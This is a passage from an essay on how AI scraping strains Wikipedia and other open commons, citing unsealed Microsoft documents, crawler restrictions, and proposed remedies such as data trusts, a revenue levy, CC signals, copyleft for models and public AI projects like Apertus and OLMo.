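Not all of these bots belong to AI companies. Search engines have always crawled Wikipedia. Views by bots that identify themselves fell from a peak of 5.9 billion in October 2023 to 3.5 billion in March 2026. The growth has come from automated traffic that doesn't identify itself, which rose from an average of 0.9 billion views a month in 2021, when Wikipedia began tracking it, to 4.5 billion in September 2025. Wikimedia's download bandwidth has also grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots copying images and other media.

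Smaller projects have less capacity to absorb scraper traffic. An engineer at OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map of the world, saw coordinated scraping from 100,000 internet addresses in a single week. AI crawlers have repeatedly knocked the open-source projects KDE, GNOME and Fedora offline. In a 2025 survey of 43 museums, libraries and similar institutions, 27 attributed recent surges in traffic to AI training bots. The institutions were partly guessing, because they couldn't tell what a bot was for when its owner was hidden.

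Scraping Wikipedia page by page does direct harm, whether or not it affects how many readers become editors. This is also the easiest harm to avoid, because Wikimedia publishes complete copies of its text that anyone can download.

### The Microsoft documents

On 17 September 2026, a US court unsealed a brief by *The New York Times* and other news publishers in their copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. It quotes internal documents in which people at both companies described something very like the paradox of reuse. *'Doom Loop'* (Koebler, 2026) reports a warning in one Microsoft document that the company's AI content strategy had started a "doom loop" that would hurt its own models and the whole web. AI products answer questions using publishers' work, so fewer people visit the publishers, who then have less money to pay for new work, and the models have less to draw on. Another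 document called language models "a product that destroys its supply chain".

*'The largest theft of labor in human history'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in Microsoft's data, its chatbot Copilot cut click-throughs to news sites by up to 94%. That is the worst case for one product, so it does not contradict the estimate of about 5% for Wikipedia, which averages over all search visits. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in 2023 that such products were "largely substitutive, period", according to *Microsoft Exec Warned AI Web Scraping Makes A Mockery Of Fair Use* (Harper, 2026).

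The most widely circulated remarks came from Brent Hecht, Microsoft's Director of Applied Science, who had earlier worked with Nick Vincent on how much search engines depend on Wikipedia. Outlets disagree about what he meant. Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that a Microsoft director called AI "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". Koebler quotes the sentence itself, in which Hecht predicts that millions of people "will soon consider" the use of their work to be such a theft. TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft in human history"* (2026) also reports it as a prediction.

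The phrase "largest theft of labor in human history" comes from a different document. Constantin and TechSpot both present it as Hecht's own view, qualified by "perhaps" or "could be", whereas Harper writes that Microsoft employees debated whether it was true. These reports quote only a fragment, so it is hard to tell how firmly Hecht held the view. Williams quotes both phrases as a Microsoft executive's agreement that the industry has committed theft, but this overstates the prediction, and Hecht is a research scientist, not an executive. An employee's opinion about theft also would not settle the moral question.

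The "doom loop" is better evidence for the critique, because Microsoft had access to its own click data and had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. Still, the publishers' lawyers chose the quotations, and the documents mostly concern businesses that depend on advertising and subscriptions. Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, so a loss of readers would affect it later and less directly.

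### Defensive enclosure

Many site owners are already responding to extractive enclosure with defensive enclosure, closing material that used to be open. Some use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, some put up paywalls, and some use blocking tools from network companies such as Cloudflare. They have reason to think that the old exchange, in which sites let crawlers in and got visitors in return, is over. According to Cloudflare, Google crawled two pages in 2020 for every visitor it sent to a publisher, and 18 by mid-2025.

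*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) measured how quickly websites began restricting crawlers, using the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text for training AI. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions had come to cover at least 5% of all the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Sites with fresh, well-edited material evidently restricted access fastest.

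The barriers also shut out people who have nothing to do with AI companies. Wikipedia's editors need to open news stories and journal articles to check citations, and Tarkowski and Valdelli note that blocks and paywalls make this harder. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so researchers who depend on its archive lose the pages that sites block, while crawlers that ignore the file can still take them. A large AI company that loses free access can buy a licence, but a university laboratory or a small developer often cannot afford one.

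Restricting access to a website resembles the English enclosures in one respect more than AI training does. Someone with legal control over a resource puts up a barrier, ends a use that everyone had enjoyed, and can then charge for entry. A newspaper that does this is at least closing off work it paid for, but Reddit's posts come from its users, who have no vote on which companies may license them.

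## Data trusts, public AI and other remedies

People who shared their work freely and dislike what AI companies did with it often turn to a stricter licence or a paywall. Molly White (2025), in *Wait, not like that*, warned that these responses "risk destroying the very commons" those people set out to build. White, a longtime Wikipedia editor, points out that a paywall keeps out readers who can't afford it, and that the puzzles websites use to stop bots also stop some disabled people. A stricter licence may not stop AI companies, since they have already trained on work whose owners reserved all rights, and where the law treats training as fair use, no licence can forbid it.

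The ACM, a society of computer scientists that publishes research, now recommends that its open-access authors choose a licence forbidding commercial use and adaptations, according to Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026). Anyone who wants to translate a paper under that licence must ask permission, while an AI company relying on fair use may not have to.

White worries that AI companies will live off the money and labour behind Wikipedia until the project fails. She doesn't mind if a child learns about compound interest from ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia. On this view, a good remedy keeps the material open to everyone and makes the heaviest users help maintain it.

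The think tank Open Future calls the problem with staying open the "paradox of open". An open licence gives everyone the same permission, but some people can do much more with it than others. A student and Google can both download all of Wikipedia, but of the two only Google can train a leading model on it and put the answers in front of billions of people. Tarkowski and Valdelli therefore want the stewards of the commons to negotiate terms and invest in AI that supports it, rather than close it or trust that openness will work out. Without negotiated terms, companies can stop contributing at any time, as Google could have when it gave Wikimedia more than $10 million before the two had any contract.

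The paradox is a good reason to doubt that openness alone spreads power, but a weaker reason to think that openness concentrates it, because charging for text would also favour the richest companies.

### Data trusts

A data trust is a body that holds or controls data for a group of people and sets the terms on which others use it. *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposed a version in which members hand a trustee their rights under data protection law, such as the right to get a copy of their data or have it erased. The trustee has a fiduciary duty of loyalty to the members and bargains for them as a group. People could choose between trusts with different policies, such as how freely they share medical records with researchers.

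Data trusts are a response to the complaint that contributors have no say. A company can ignore one person who threatens to withdraw their data, but perhaps not 100,000. The early pilots, however, dealt with data such as family doctors' patient records, which are very different from the text used to train language models. Data protection law covers information about a person, so it wouldn't cover a Wikipedia editor's article about chlorine. Huang and Siddarth make a similar objection to using individual data rights for models trained on a commons.

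A fiduciary trust might do more good with people's chatbot conversations, which now contain some of the answers that would once have been posted on Stack Overflow. Users can request copies of their own conversations. A trust could collect these copies, remove personal details and publish the useful answers, although someone would have to check them all.

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a public data trust in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. Instead of enrolling members, a public body would scrape the web itself and license the collection to commercial developers for a percentage of the revenue from their models. The public would gain income and some control over how companies use the data, but individual authors would be no more able to refuse than they are now.

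The obvious difficulty is that developers can scrape the web for themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest a mix of positive incentives, verification and regulation to make them use only the trust's data:

- The trust has to offer something better than a developer's own scrape. It could clean the text, add archives that public institutions have never put online, and reduce the risk of lawsuits.
- A developer could take this and go on scraping, so someone has to check. One method is for the developer to save copies of the model throughout training, with a record of the data used at each stage. An auditor then reruns a stretch of the training and sees whether it produces nearly the same weights. This can expose undeclared data, but it would be harder to catch a developer who declared text written by another model that had itself trained on scraped pages.
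- Few companies would volunteer for such an audit, so a regulator might have to demand one before a model goes on sale.

Without the last of these, the trust is weak wherever training is fair use, because a developer doesn't need its permission. It is even weaker with material that is already free, such as Wikipedia's text. European law offers more leverage because it lets rightsholders opt out of commercial text and data mining, as Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix (2026) explain in *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI*. A trust could opt out for thousands of authors at once and then sell access, though not for works in the public domain.

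Instead of compelling developers to use the trust, a government could probably raise the same money with a tax, which would not put a public body in charge of every commercial model's training data.

White prefers union-style collective bargaining. Unions can strike, but Wikipedia's editors cannot take back text they have already released under an irrevocable licence. They could refuse to write more, but that would hurt readers first.

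### Selling a better service

Wikimedia Enterprise, which the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2021, charges companies for a fast and reliable feed of Wikipedia and its sister projects, though the text itself stays free. Google signed up in 2022. In January 2026 Wikipedia announced agreements with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity but did not disclose the prices, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*.

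Wikimedia Enterprise meets White's standard well, because ordinary readers lose nothing and heavy users help pay for the servers. In the 2024–25 financial year, it reported revenue of $8.3 million and expenses of $4.4 million. This was its first full year of profit, and it has now repaid the Wikimedia Foundation's investment.

The surplus of $3.9 million almost matches the Foundation's bill for internet hosting, which was about $4 million, according to NabuKudurru (2026) in *A Layup Easy Proposal for Wikimedia at 25*. Hosting doesn't include the engineers who deal with the crawlers. Enterprise therefore answers the narrow complaint about running costs rather well, but it would do little to offset a long-term loss of readers and donors, since its revenue was only 4% of the Foundation's total. Payment is also voluntary, and a company that declines can get the same text from the free downloads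 or keep scraping.

Paying the Foundation is also different from paying the people who write the encyclopedia. NabuKudurru, a Wikipedia contributor, calculates that the Foundation spent $114 million on salaries and benefits in 2024–25 and $28.7 million on grants. He or she wants it to spend at least 25% of its revenue on the community, including paid work for volunteers. Another editor replied that experienced Wikipedians mostly ask for better tools and the staff to build them, and that the proposal seemed designed to make people stop being volunteers. This disagreement will matter more if the Foundation receives more money from AI companies. A contract between Amazon and the Foundation gives editors no say over the rules, whereas users had a say in the lasting commons that Ostrom studied.

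### A levy on AI services

In *Beyond AI and copyright*, Paul Keller (2025) of Open Future proposed a compulsory levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. His premise is that companies take most of the gain and return little. The money would go to creators and publishers, but also to public broadcasters, museums and archives, open projects such as Wikipedia, and public AI.

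Companies would owe the levy when they sell an AI service, whatever they did during training. Keller explains in a later Bot Populi essay, *Who Pays for the Commons*, that nobody knows at the training stage what a model will earn, and that tracing its value back to particular texts is nearly impossible. Charging at the point of sale avoids both problems and exempts researchers and people who release open models, although a firm that sold access to an open model would presumably have to pay.

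Keller gives no rate, so the following figures are only an illustration. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted $100 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July. The Wikimedia Foundation spent $208.5 million in its latest financial year. A levy of 1% would give:

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion a year

$1 billion ÷ $208.5 million ≈ 4.8

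Two companies would thus pay almost five times what it costs to run the Foundation, and about 120 times what Enterprise earned in 2024–25. Wikipedia would get only part of this, because Keller has many other recipients in mind. Annualized revenue is also extrapolated from a shorter period, and no single country could easily tax all that revenue. Even so, a low rate would greatly increase the funding of most shared projects.

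A study for the European Parliament (2025) concluded that end users, rather than AI firms, bear most of the cost of copyright royalties. Users would probably also pay at least part of a levy on revenue. The levy could still be justified, since people who use a chatbot benefit from the commons and could reasonably help to maintain it. But supporters could no longer describe it as simply recovering the companies' profits.

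Deciding who gets the money may be harder than collecting it. Keller insists that it must reach people outside the copyright system, and expects politicians to get this wrong. In December 2025, a working paper from India's government proposed a compulsory payment linked to AI revenue that would go only to registered rightsholders. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, has also called for a revenue levy on every commercial provider in Europe. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, the money would fund new content and support Europe's cultural sectors, and in return developers would be shielded from liability for training on material accessible online. Publishers and record labels have lobbyists and membership lists, which the editors of a small Wikipedia generally lack, so a levy could easily miss the people whose claim is at the centre of the enclosure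 critique. No government has tried Keller's version, and Open Future accepts in *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* that it needs more work.

### From preference signals to conditions

Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the licences that Wikipedia and many others use, began with a gentler approach. In June 2025 it published a draft of "CC signals", a standard way for holders of collections to tell AI developers what they would like in return for the use of their material. The options included credit and a contribution in money or in kind. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the contribution could go to the creators or to the wider "ecosystem from which you are benefiting". Creative Commons hoped that many people making the same request would create a norm, as its licences had for sharing.

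White was interested but doubted that requests alone would sway AI companies, given how they had treated authors so far. Creative Commons now seems to largely agree. Its *Update on CC Signals* (April 2026) announced that the project was "no longer limited to signaling preferences". Credit, originally one of the preferences, is to become a requirement. Developers often object that a language model cannot identify which texts shaped an answer. Creative Commons replies that many products now look up documents before answering and can identify exactly which ones they used.

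The organisation is also designing a legal tool for libraries, archives and other holders of large collections. It would let them set enforceable terms for access, with more conditions for those who copy in bulk and none for public-interest uses such as research and preservation. They would not have to choose between allowing unrestricted access and blocking all automated access.

The tool is not ready. Creative Commons first planned a test version for November 2025, but after a meeting in Chicago in early November 2026, it expected to release one in early 2027.

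Terms of access also share a weakness with AI companies' own terms of use, because a developer who copies the collection from someone who reposted it has not agreed to them. To prevent that, a library would have to restrict what its ordinary users may pass on, which would return it to White's dilemma. Conditional access will probably work best for large collections that keep changing, because old copies soon lose their value.

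### Copyleft for models

The first draft of CC signals included another option, allowing only open-source AI models to use a file. SiliconANGLE reported that creators could ask for freely licensed weights, or for the development tools to be open as well. This extends copyleft to models and directly addresses the complaint that companies turn shared material into private products.

If Wikipedia's share-alike licence applied to models trained on its text, a company that distributed such a model would have to credit the editors and let anyone copy, change and sell it on the same terms. Share-alike software licences are less clear about what the company would have to release. They require the source code, meaning the form a programmer would use to make changes. For a model, that might be only the weights, or it might also include the training code and the training data, which the company often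 has no right to publish.

Licences can also conflict. The Linux kernel uses version 2 of the GNU General Public License, many other programs use version 3, and a programmer cannot lawfully distribute a program that combines code licensed only under version 2 with code under version 3. A model that legally counted as an adaptation of both could not lawfully be released. Most large models were trained on code of both kinds.

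In practice the duty may never arise, because a company may not need permission to train and doesn't distribute a model that it keeps on its own servers. White notes that Creative Commons itself thinks training should not infringe copyright by default. Even a programmer who won in court would be more likely to get damages or an order to stop than an order to publish the model's weights.

A legislature could create the duty by statute. Closed developers might respond by leaving out share-alike material, and their chatbots would then rely on worse sources than Wikipedia. Compulsory release would also be irreversible, and for the most capable models it would let anyone remove the safeguards against misuse. Huang and Siddarth suggest giving companies a milder duty to contribute high-quality data to the commons. This is less satisfying in principle, but a company could do it without giving away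 its main product, and the commons would get material that people can read and correct.

### Public AI

The remedies so far try to change what private AI companies do, while public AI would build an alternative to those companies. A system is public AI if everyone can use it, it serves public goals, and the public controls it democratically. A free open-weight model from a commercial company may meet the first condition, but the company still decides what to build next and whether to release it.

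The language model Apertus is probably the closest example of public AI. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and published the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. They left out sites that had blocked AI crawlers, even where copies of the pages from before the block existed. The research programme behind Apertus started with 20 million Swiss francs in grants and more than 10 million hours of processor time on a public supercomputer.

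The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, develops OLMo and publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the weights, also under Apache 2.0. Olmo 3, from November 2025, trained on about six trillion tokens. The institute put the cost of its larger model at $2.75 million, based on 1,024 processors running for 56 days at $2 an hour each. That figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $152 million for the institute's open models in 2025.

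Both projects meet the condition of open access and can fairly claim to have public goals, but they are less clearly under democratic control. Swiss voters have some indirect influence over their federal universities, but the Allen Institute is private, and neither project gives a vote to the people who wrote the training text.

Critics object that public models are weaker than the leading private ones. When Apertus came out, its larger version roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1, then more than a year old, on general language tests. Olmo 3, trained on far less data, came close to Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size. The best closed models were well ahead of both, and still are. The gap may not matter much for translation, teaching or research on how models work, and a library might gladly accept a weaker model whose training data it can inspect. But most people who need the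 best coding assistant will keep paying a private company for it, so public AI would leave most of the private gain untouched.

Keller recognises that scale is the main difficulty, since levy revenue alone would not pay for the computing power, data and models. He thinks the European Union is the most realistic body to try. He compares the idea to the founding of public broadcasters when television arrived, which met with a mixed reception at a Brussels panel, according to CEPIC's *Open Future advocates a radical idea* (2025). An important difference is that a public broadcaster pays people to make new programmes, while a public model mostly reuses what others have made.

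A more awkward objection is that a public chatbot would draw readers away from Wikipedia just as a private one does. Public ownership alone does not prevent this. Tarkowski and Valdelli want Wikimedia and public AI developers to build and govern such services together by 2030. A shared service could, for example, let a reader who spots a mistake go straight to the article and correct it. Links alone are unlikely to keep readers coming to Wikipedia, since Google's AI Overviews include links and still reduce visits to it.

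Public AI would also compete for funding with the encyclopedias, archives and small-language projects that it draws on. If a government can afford only one of the two, there is a good case for funding these sources first, because every later model can use them, while a model goes out of date within a year or two.
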